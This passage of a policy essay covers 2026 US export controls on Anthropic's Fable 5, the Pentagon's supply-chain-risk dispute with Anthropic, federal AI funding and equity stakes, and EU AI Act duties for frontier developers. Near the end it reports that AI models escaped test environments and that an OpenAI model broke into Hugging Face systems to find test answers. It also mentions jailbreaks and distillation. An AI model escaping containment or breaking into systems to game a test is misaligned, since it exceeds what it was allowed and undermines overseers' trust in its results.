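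The letter actually stopped access to the running model, and on this point the essay's objections are strong. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these regulations. The deemed-export rule exempts object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code.

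Commerce's best answer is that hosted access allows distillation, in which someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories do this. If enough answers can transfer part of a model's ability, hosted access gives away more than an ordinary cloud service does. The essay replies that the rule exempts object code despite a similar risk, but regulators could reasonably treat the two risks differently. A bigger difficulty for Commerce is that distillation requires bulk use, so it would justify limiting how much foreign customers can ask, or banning particular laboratories, much more easily than banning all foreigners from using the model.

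In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless (2026) makes the government's case from an export lawyer's point of view. Export law has always covered intangible technology as well as goods, and a model with both civilian and cyberattack uses is the kind of thing it exists to control. If officials believe that a jailbreak could give foreigners access to such abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical argument later. This is a good argument for having such a power, but it doesn't establish that Congress has granted it, because a power to stop exports quickly applies only where there is an export.

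In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein reads the bill as a sign that existing law doesn't normally cover software that people use over the internet. Sanctions law goes further in one respect, since the Treasury already restricts some cloud services to Russia. But sanctions law also bars controls on "informational materials", which may well include a model's answers.

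The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have given Commerce a firmer legal basis for restricting models by adding model weights to the export-control list. It would also have limited chip exports to particular countries. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, saying it stifled innovation. Thirteen months later, Commerce had no published category for models and relied on a letter instead. However, the rule's model provisions concerned weights, so they might not have covered an ordinary foreign subscriber.

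The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, before the courts could properly examine whether it had the power to impose them, and did not give up its claim to that power.

### The policy objections

The R Street Institute also criticised the directive on practical grounds. Export controls rely on things that inspectors can track, such as serial numbers and storage sites, and a hosted model has none of these. People sign up with an email address and can disguise their location with commercial software, and an American can always forward an answer to someone abroad. Commerce therefore could not have enforced a ban on foreigners alone, but it could enforce a total shutdown effectively because only one company had to comply.

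R Street also describes the directive as the compulsory pre-clearance that the June order had disclaimed. That slightly overstates it, since Anthropic did not need permission to launch Fable 5, and the directive was closer to a product recall. But for a developer deciding whether to spend heavily on a launch, the risk of a recall three days later may matter nearly as much as a requirement to get permission first.

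Its more lasting objection is that Washington has shown other governments it can cut off foreign users of an American model without notice or a public explanation, which gives them a reason to build or buy alternatives. According to Semafor, European officials were already expressing frustration in June at how much their access depended on decisions in Washington.

### A request to OpenAI

In the same month, without any letter, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners because of the model's advanced capabilities. OpenAI did so on 26 June, the day Commerce let some organisations use Mythos 5 again. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* quotes OpenAI's objection that it did not "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default".

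Under the June order, the developer and the government choose early partners together before a wider release. With GPT-5.6, only users the government approved could use the model at first. OpenAI had no legal duty to agree, but it had just seen the government take its main competitor's best models off the market after a similar request failed. The government held back the release without issuing an order that OpenAI could have challenged in court.

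### The Pentagon and the "supply-chain risk"

Anthropic's conflict with the government had begun months earlier, over what the military could do with Claude. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used a special version named Claude Gov since March 2025. The terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them after delivery and could not see what the military asked the model.

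In autumn 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to control lethal weapons on its own, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. The department held that no supplier should have a veto over military operations.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic on 24 February 2026 and gave it three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he threatened either to designate it a supply-chain risk or to compel it under the Defense Production Act. The first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, and the second that national security depended on it.

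Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even on work unrelated to defence. In early March the department issued formal designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

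| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious changes or other subversion of a national-security system | Sabotage, malicious changes, extracting data or otherwise manipulating a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
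| Result | Judge ruled for Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | Panel ruled for the Pentagon 2-1, 25 September 2026 |

Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California had suspended the government's measures in the spring and then ruled against most of them. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) holds that Section 3252 covers covert acts such as hidden malicious code, not open insistence on contract terms. The government no longer argued that Anthropic could access a deployed model, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The government had also skipped required steps. The department had not recorded which milder measures it considered. The regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic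 at the time.

Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. Michael's memo, written one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome, listed the company's growing hostility "through the press" among the reasons the risk had increased. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Officials would be unlikely to seek a new contract with Anthropic if they feared sabotage by the company.

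The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for forbidding contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had exceeded presidential power, and Lin confirmed that the Pentagon is free to stop buying Claude. The designation went beyond a customer's choice of supplier because it also restricted what other companies could buy, which is closer to a gatekeeper's role.

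The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. In April it declined to suspend the FASCSA designation, weighing the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Its September ruling rests largely on the word "manipulate". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that the majority read the word to include training a model to refuse certain tasks, whatever the supplier's motive.

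Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, reasoned that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage" when commanders needed it. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Katsas pointed to tasks Claude had already refused for government users. The worry is reasonable even though Anthropic has no access to the model after delivery, because a developer shapes a model's refusals in training. But every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Anthropic differed from the others in refusing to sign the "all lawful uses" clause. The majority treated this refusal to sign as the true reason for the exclusion and therefore rejected the claim of retaliation.

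Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that Congress wrote the law to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, and that under the majority's reading a contractor must accept the Secretary's demands or risk being officially labeled a threat to national security.

The two rulings are compatible under the statutes because the definitions differ, but their accounts of why the Pentagon acted are much harder to reconcile. In practice, the Pentagon may bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it, but it cannot stop those contractors from using Claude elsewhere.

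On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could cover every government contractor. Former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those who supported the request. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are not much to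 base a forecast on. The court had not announced a decision by early December.

### Deciding case by case

The best argument for acting against one model at a time is speed. The Commerce Department stopped worldwide use of Fable 5 within hours, while a new regulation would have taken months. If the jailbreak had given anyone who asked access to the abilities of Mythos, months would have been far too long to wait. Anthropic doesn't dispute that the government should be able to block a dangerous model. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had proposed such a power, provided it relied on outside assessment and included protection against favouritism.

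But other developers could not learn from the letter or its withdrawal how serious a jailbreak must be before the government intervenes. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting their own scale. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. The jailbreak in the Amazon report would have scored low on the first two, by Anthropic's account. With a public threshold of this kind, the government would also have had to explain why it did not act against comparable models.

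It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a restriction is a safety measure or a punishment. Hegseth welcomed the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out, which made it harder to see them as a neutral response to Amazon's findings. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* raises the broader concern that a government can use model reviews and export controls to discipline companies it considers uncooperative. The evidence of a punitive motive is much stronger in the Pentagon case, where a court examined the internal record, than in the Fable case, where the government had a specific report from a credible company.

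Court review came too late to help in June, and in the Pentagon dispute courts have given two different answers after more than half a year. General legislation would help only if it contained a real limit. Congress passed FASCSA, a general law, years before the dispute, yet on the majority's reading it lets a defence secretary exclude almost any AI supplier whose model refuses something. Section 3252 constrained the same secretary because it requires an adversary. For export controls, Congress would have to decide whether remote use of a model is an export and what Commerce must show before cutting off that use. The House-passed version of the Remote Access Security Act addresses the first question.

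## What does the US government fund, buy and own?

On 21 January 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank joined President Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres over four years. The companies and their investors were to provide the money, with no federal contribution. Announcements like this make it easy to overestimate federal spending on AI, so it helps to sort the best-known sums by who pays.

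| Item | Who pays | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate data centres | OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and other investors | Up to $500 billion | Private plan |
| CHIPS Act support for chipmaking | Federal government | About $52 billion | In law since 2022 |
| Intel share deal (from CHIPS money) | Federal government | $8.9 billion | $5.7 billion paid at once, the rest in stages |
| Genesis Mission, AI for science | Federal government | More than $5 billion | Announced commitments |
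| Genesis Mission partners | Companies and non-profits | More than $800 million | Pledges, partly in computing credits |
| Pentagon contracts with four AI developers | Federal government | Up to $800 million | Ceilings on spending |

### Land, power and chips

Much of what the government offers data-centre builders costs it little. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up environmental reviews for large data centres and to make federal land available. The Department of Energy chose four of its own sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, where private companies would build the data centres and pay for them. The idea of using federal land came from Biden, who ordered agencies to lease out sites in his last week in office.

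The federal government sometimes helps finance power generation. In November 2025 the Department of Energy lent the power company Constellation $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft has agreed to buy the electricity. Constellation must repay the loan, so the subsidy is the cheaper credit, and Microsoft benefits only indirectly.

Chip factories receive far more. The CHIPS Act provides some $52 billion in grants and loan guarantees, according to the Los Angeles Times opinion column *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026). In July 2025 Congress also raised the tax credit for building chip factories from 25% to 35% of the investment. The credit has no overall cap, so its cost rises with every new factory. AI developers receive none of this money directly, but if the policy works, they will get a more secure supply of chips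 some years later.

The government also promotes American AI abroad. Another order of July 2025 set up a programme, run by the Commerce Department, in which groups of companies offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, cloud services and models, with help from American diplomats and export lenders. Eleven months later, the department cut off foreign users of Anthropic's Fable 5, which probably made American AI less attractive to foreign buyers.

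### The Genesis Mission

Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in scientific research, by executive order in November 2025. The White House leads it, and the Department of Energy builds most of it. The department owns 17 national laboratories and some of the world's largest supercomputers. The mission's main product is the American Science and Security Platform, which gives researchers access to federal data, computing power and AI tools. The mission's stated goal is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

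The Department of Energy is adding several supercomputers with commercial partners, including Lux with AMD, and Equinox and Solstice with Oracle and Nvidia (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026). When the partners announced Solstice in October 2025, they said it would have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. A machine of that size could train a capable general-purpose model, although OpenAI already had several times as much computing power at the end of 2025.

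Through the Genesis Mission, the US government plans to build AI for science and to use frontier models built by companies. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes projects to train models on rare childhood cancers, to detect disease earlier from veterans' health and genetic records, and to search more than 150 petabytes of NASA data for discoveries. Other projects would shorten the design and testing of parts for conventional and nuclear weapons. Some will train "foundation models", but for specialised subjects such as roads and building materials. For general-purpose models, the mission relies on companies. In July 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in pledges from the mission's partners, including access to their models, computing credits and cash.

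The total federal funding for the mission is unclear. In March 2026 the Energy Department offered $293 million in research funding. By July the White House was citing more than $5 billion in commitments from over 15 agencies. Skinner (2026), writing for the innovation-policy group SSTI, instead describes 278 awards by the Energy Department alone as "sharing up to $5 billion". Universities lead 168 of these projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits 4. Neither description gives the agencies' annual spending. The executive order, as quoted by the supercomputing specialist Lockwood, makes the mission's joint funding competitions "subject to available appropriations", so they depend on Congress for money.

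Some of the money may also replace other science funding. Deborah Ross, a Democratic member of Congress, welcomed the mission but pointed out that the administration had proposed a 7% cut to the Energy Department's Office of Science and had cancelled billions of dollars in grants, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The department's chief of staff, Carl Coe, acknowledged in April that the mission's ability to keep to its timetable would depend partly on funding, according to FedScoop (2026). Even if agencies spent the full $5 billion in one year, that would be about half of what Anthropic spent in 2025.

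### The Pentagon as a customer

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The Decoder reports that the agreements run for two years and are prototype contracts that fall outside normal procurement rules. The ceiling averages $100 million a year per company, or about 1% of Anthropic's total spending in 2025. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered civilian agencies a year's use of their models for $1. No leading developer depends on the federal government for its income, which limits what Washington can achieve by switching suppliers.

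This form of contract saves time but leaves the public less informed, because such agreements don't have to appear on USASpending.gov, the government's public spending database, as Poulson points out. Much of what outsiders know comes from a freedom-of-information lawsuit. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted. The companies had agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting" and automated decision-making, so the Pentagon was paying for the development of military tools as well as for access to existing models.

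In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to extend these agreements to its classified networks. Anthropic rejected the terms and was soon designated a supply-chain risk, but Google and OpenAI updated their contracts, and the Pentagon later signed similar deals with Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and the start-up Reflection, according to Punto Informatico's *Il Pentagono vuole un modello più permissivo da OpenAI*.

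The Pentagon moved quickly to replace Claude. On 10 September, Under Secretary Emil Michael estimated that the department had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models and would finish by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven, the Palantir software that helps the military analyse intelligence and choose targets, had switched months earlier and now offered ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. He had negotiated against Anthropic, so his comparison is not neutral. He made a sounder argument that the Pentagon should not have relied on a single supplier, whichever it was, because the best model changes every few months.

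The Pentagon provides AI models for unclassified work through a portal called GenAI.mil. Google's Gemini was the only model on it until 31 August 2026, when ChatGPT and Grok joined (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). RBC-Ukraine's *ChatGPT і Grok заходять у Пентагон* reports more than 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million, though this figure doesn't measure how useful they find the portal. One official told Vincent that a private Claude subscription at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, where staff could not build AI agents or connect the model to their email.

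The new suppliers' terms are in dispute. One of the released papers called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates" in some military uses. OpenAI says that this was a draft, that it rejected the phrase and that the signed contract does not contain it. TechRadar's *The Pentagon reportedly asked OpenAI to provide an AI* reports that a Pentagon lawyer confirmed the document was genuine, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI has not published the full contract, but the latest public version forbids using OpenAI's models for mass surveillance of Americans or to control autonomous weapons, Punto Informatico reports. Those are close to the two limits that Anthropic refused to give up. If they are equally binding in OpenAI's contract, the Pentagon objected more to Anthropic's insistence on the limits than to the limits themselves, but the redactions make that impossible to check.

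### How the government came to own part of Intel

Intel was once America's leading chipmaker, but it missed the AI boom and needed cash to build factories that would make chips for other companies. The Biden administration awarded it up to $7.9 billion under the CHIPS Act, payable as Intel finished buildings and reached production targets. Intel also won $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the government. By August 2025 it had received only $2.2 billion, and the Trump administration was holding back the rest while it sought new terms.

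On 7 August Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over investments in China. Four days later Tan visited the White House, and Trump then praised him. On 18 August a Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, telephoned Intel's finance chief and offered to release the money in exchange for about a tenth of the company. According to Intel's notes of the call, which emerged through a shareholder lawsuit, Shapiro warned against making the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) reports that the notes also mention the benefits of "having a friend in this administration", including help with customers. Intel signed on 22 August.

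Intel published the main terms that day:

- The government would put $8.9 billion into Intel stock: the $5.7 billion in unpaid grants and the $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave. Together with the $2.2 billion already paid, this makes $11.1 billion.
- In return it would get 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, below the market price. This came to 9.9% of the company.
- It would have no board seat and no special right to information, and would vote with Intel's board on most matters.
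- It could buy another 5% at $20 a share within five years, but only if Intel gave up majority ownership of its factory business.

The government paid for its Intel shares with money it had already promised the company as grants, although Trump has boasted that it paid nothing. The extra cost fell on Intel's other shareholders, who now own a smaller part of the company. The government also dropped the construction and production milestones for the money it released early, along with its rights to reclaim the first $2.2 billion or share in the resulting profits. Those conditions were its assurance of getting factories for its money. As an owner, it has very little control over what Intel builds, and less than it had as a funder.

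The US government's investment in Intel has gained value so far, but with large swings. The 433.3 million shares cost $8.9 billion and were worth $61.7 billion when Intel's price peaked on 30 June 2026. The price fell almost 29% on 30 October after a weak forecast, according to The Vanguard USA's *Intel stock falls nearly 29%, US stake loses $12 billion* (2026). The shares were worth $27.1 billion on 1 December, by the Los Angeles Times' figures.

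These valuations count shares that the government doesn't have yet. According to Kasanmascheff's *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel*, Intel issued about 275 million shares at closing and set aside another 159 million, which it releases as the government pays for Secure Enclave work. By late September 2026 it had released about 24 million of these. That put the government's holding at roughly 299 million shares, worth about $18.7 billion at the December price, which is still about three times what it had paid for them.

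The legality of the deal is disputed. The shareholder, Richard Paisner, calls it extortion and blames the directors for giving in. The Commerce Department relies on a clause of the CHIPS Act that lets it enter into such "transactions as may be necessary". Intel's lawyers answer that there was some negotiation and that the deal made the remaining grants available at once, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why did Intel give the US government a 10% stake?*, which summarises a *WIRED* investigation. The Los Angeles Times gives some support to the claim that there was negotiation. It reports that Commerce originally asked for an option on a further 9.9% of Intel, about twice what it finally got.

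The Intel deal became a model for others. By December 2026 the government had stakes in 41 companies, from small mining firms to Intel, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

### A share of chip sales to China

The government also takes a share of the revenue from some chip exports. In August 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold to China, which they could not sell there without an export licence. The share is 25% for more advanced chips, according to a second lawsuit by Paisner, against Nvidia's directors. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) also describes a January 2026 licensing rule that requires such payments, but estimates the government's share at 15–20%. Nvidia denies making any illegal agreement, and its lawyers say it only confirmed that it would follow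 federal regulations.

The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and critics argue that this amounts to one.

Export controls are meant to keep sensitive technology from rivals. Taking a percentage of each sale gives the government a financial reason to approve exports that its security officials might otherwise refuse.

### Proposals for shares in AI developers

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly first raised the idea of a public stake with the administration in 2025. On 2 July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported early talks about a 5% stake. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) values that stake at about $42.6 billion, based on investors' $852 billion valuation of OpenAI in March. The shares would go into a vehicle like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil wealth and pays dividends. OpenAI wanted other leading developers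 to give up 5% too, and Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* names Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta.

Senator Bernie Sanders plans a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on the largest AI companies. The government would get votes and board seats, and citizens would receive the returns as direct payments, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested a basic income financed by taxes on AI companies, according to Chivers (2026), *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake*.

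Trump liked the general idea. In June he told reporters that the public could "essentially become a partner" in AI companies and that talks should move forward very soon. But by early December neither OpenAI nor the White House had announced any terms. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake as of July. The value of a stake in OpenAI has meanwhile risen. Bloomberg's *OpenAI in US$30 billion round talks with UAE funds, BlackRock* (2026) reports that the company has been seeking new investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, which would make a 5% stake worth about $70 billion.

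In late November, Trump said of a government stake in Nvidia, "maybe I should do it", and added that it was probably not too late. Primack reports that senior White House officials have said people should take the remark seriously. Nvidia has no unpaid CHIPS grants for the government to convert, so the Intel deal can't simply be repeated.

The same difficulty applies to OpenAI, and people familiar with its talks told the *Financial Times* that a deal might need an act of Congress. A company could perhaps donate shares without one, but paying the proceeds to citizens from a government fund would be harder, because the Treasury can spend only what Congress appropriates. Sanders's tax would need a law.

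### Should the public own part of the AI companies?

Sanders argues that AI companies built their models on humanity's collective knowledge, so the wealth should not go to a handful of billionaires. Public ownership would also give people whose jobs are at risk a share in the gains, and perhaps a reason to accept the technology. OpenAI has made a similar case since April, arguing that citizens who own no shares would otherwise miss out.

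A 5% stake in OpenAI, at the $1.4 trillion valuation, would be worth about $200 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. A fund that paid out 4% of that a year would send everyone about $8. OpenAI still spends more cash than it brings in, so for now even that money would have to come from selling shares. A 5% stake is therefore mostly symbolic unless AI companies become many times more valuable or, as OpenAI proposes, several of them take part. Sanders's 50% stake would be worth ten times as much per company, but it would also give the government a large say in running the companies.

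The main objection is that the government would be shareholder and regulator at once. The Commerce Department already holds the Intel shares, grants the licences for chip exports and houses the centre that tests frontier models. If it also held shares in OpenAI, delaying an OpenAI model would reduce the value of the department's own investment. A separate fund without voting rights, such as the one Kalash proposes, would keep the shares away from the officials who make such decisions. But a president who treats the share price as a personal success, as Trump has done with Intel, would still be tempted to favour the company.

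Trump's private investments make the problem worse. IBTimes UK's *Trump's NVIDIA Stake Idea Puts His Estimated $6M-$71M Stock Holdings in Focus* cites a *Washington Post* estimate, based on financial disclosures, that he held between $6 million and $71 million of Nvidia stock in September 2026. The White House says independent institutions manage his portfolio, and the disclosures don't show that he directed any trade.

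Government stakes could also protect the leading companies. OpenAI's plan covers the largest developers, so a start-up would compete against rivals whose success benefits the Treasury. If one of those rivals ran out of money, the government would have a reason, as a shareholder, to rescue it. OpenAI's finance chief suggested government support in late 2025 but quickly backed down, while Altman insisted that the market should deal with the company's failures. According to The Decoder, however, OpenAI was also asking the White House for grants and loan guarantees to expand industrial capacity.

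Taxes would avoid much of this. The federal government already takes 21% of corporate profits, and a higher rate for AI companies would raise money from whichever ones succeed. Officials would still gain from the industry's success, but not from the success of particular companies. Shares, however, let the government benefit from a rise in a company's value before it makes any profit, which could matter if profits are many years away.

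There is little evidence so far that owning a stake in a company has softened the government's treatment of it. Intel lost more than half its market value between June and December 2026 without a reported rescue. The government can also influence a company without owning any of it. When Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive in November, it cited the views of senior US officials on national security, and Trump claimed credit.

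### A new industrial policy?

*The Big AI State* (Chen, 2026), a policy brief from the research institute Data & Society, argues that the administration is coordinating the AI market by reducing the risk of building data centres and power plants, opening foreign markets to American AI infrastructure and buying stakes in key suppliers. Chen considers this the beginning of a new industrial policy, a deliberate effort by the state to shape which industries grow, and expects it to harm workers, communities and the environment.

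Chen is right that "deregulation" is a poor name for these policies, since the government has lent money for power, opened federal land, built supercomputers and taken shares in dozens of companies. But much of this isn't new. The CHIPS Act was already industrial policy, and Biden had started to offer federal land for data centres. Trump added a demand for something in return, such as shares from Intel or revenue from Nvidia.

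"Coordinating" also suggests more planning than the deals show. The CHIPS grants had public criteria and construction milestones, but Intel's new terms resulted from a few days of pressure and removed the milestones. The government has become a larger owner while requiring less factory construction. Private companies finance most of the data centres and all of the leading AI models. From Washington, they mostly need permission to build, connect to the grid and sell abroad.

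## What does EU law require of frontier developers, and has it been loosened?

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers frontier models directly. American developers have faced export law, procurement law and presidential agreements, but Congress wrote none of these for frontier models. The Act applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Its duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance.

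Much of the Act covers the use of AI in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and medical devices, rather than the models themselves. In the summer of 2026 the EU postponed the rules for these "high-risk" uses and, within a week, started enforcing the rules for models. The Heinrich Böll Foundation describes Brussels as scaling back its AI law, which fits the postponement but not the start of enforcement for models.

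### Duties on every general-purpose model

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, which is hard for a developer to measure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore offer a rough test, under which a model qualifies if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can produce language or turn text into images or video. A model with a billion parameters typically reaches that threshold, so the category includes far more than frontier models. The guidelines don't bind the EU's courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

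According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer of such a model must:

- keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need about its abilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content;
- appoint a representative in the EU, if the company is based elsewhere.

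Developers who release an open-source model free of charge are exempt from the documentation duties and from appointing a representative, unless the model poses systemic risk. Companies that adapt someone else's model take on their own duties only if the adaptation uses more than about a third of the original training compute. A European start-up that fine-tunes a frontier model for hospitals will almost never reach that level.

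### The 10^25 threshold

Heavier duties apply to a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, meaning one whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations.

A developer can contest the presumption with evidence, such as benchmark scores, that its model falls well short of the leading ones. Pointing to the model's safeguards won't help, because the Commission counts them as part of complying with the duties. The duties continue to apply while the Commission decides.

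The rules for counting training compute matter for models near the threshold. The total includes compute used for fine-tuning and for generating private training data with another model, including samples the developer discards. It excludes failed experiments, safety tests and, when a developer distils a smaller model from a larger one, the compute used to train the larger model. A company could therefore produce a very capable model by distillation and stay below the threshold, and the Commission would have to designate that model individually.

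Above the threshold, the developer must notify the Commission, test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the hardware it runs on. These risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

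### What begins during training

Developers must first notify the Commission if a model will exceed the compute threshold. Because they reserve their chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main pre-training run starts, and to report within two weeks if it will exceed the threshold. They don't need permission to keep training or to release the model, and don't have to wait for an answer. Under the American order of June 2026, by contrast, a developer may ask officials to assess an unfinished model but doesn't have to tell them it exists. The Commission also treats the main pre-training run as the start of the model's life, so risk assessment, mitigation and security work begin with training and continue for as long as the model is in use.

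The Act's definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* takes this to mean that the Act regulates only models on the EU market, which seems to conflict with duties that begin during training. The Commission's guidelines more or less resolve this by considering what the company intends to do with the model. Under them, a company that trains a model intending to offer it in the EU should give early notification. An experimental model that never leaves the laboratory is not covered.

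The Act is hardest to apply to a powerful model that a developer keeps for its own staff. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), purely internal use can keep an ordinary model outside the rules, but not a model with systemic risk. The rules still depend on a link to the EU market, however, and a model used only to speed up research in San Francisco may never have one. The Act could therefore miss some of the most capable models while they are being used to build their successors. Supplying a model to a European company in the course of business creates that link even if the company pays nothing, so a limited release like Anthropic's Project Glasswing would probably bring its model under the Act once a European partner joined.

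AI models escaped from test environments in 2026, and whether their developers had to report this under EU law depends partly on whether the models were on the EU market or on their way to it. One of the models, from OpenAI, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in search of test answers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The Commission regards serious cyberattacks related to a model as incidents that the developer must report. But it declined to discuss which versions were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

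### The attempt to do without binding rules

These duties nearly didn't make it into the law. In November 2023, while the European Parliament was pressing for binding rules on large models, France, Germany and Italy proposed in a joint paper that developers follow codes of conduct instead, at first without sanctions. They wanted the law to focus on how people use AI. The December compromise kept the binding duties, but limited the heavier ones to the most capable models and let developers show compliance by following a code.

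Mistral, the main company they wanted to protect, later signed the whole code. A government with a promising developer at home evidently has a reason to weaken rules aimed mostly at large foreign companies, even when the domestic developer can accept those rules. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany were still pressing for a higher threshold in 2025, after the negotiations had ended, to ease the burden on local firms.

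### The Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which was published in July 2025. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, cover all general-purpose models, while the third, on safety and security, covers only those with systemic risk. Developers who sign the safety chapter write a framework for judging when a risk is unacceptable and report to the AI Office on how each new model performs against it.

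Signing the Code is voluntary, but the legal duties apply whether or not a company signs. If a company signs, the Commission mainly checks whether it follows the Code, and may count this in its favour when setting a fine. A company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies with its duties, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models.

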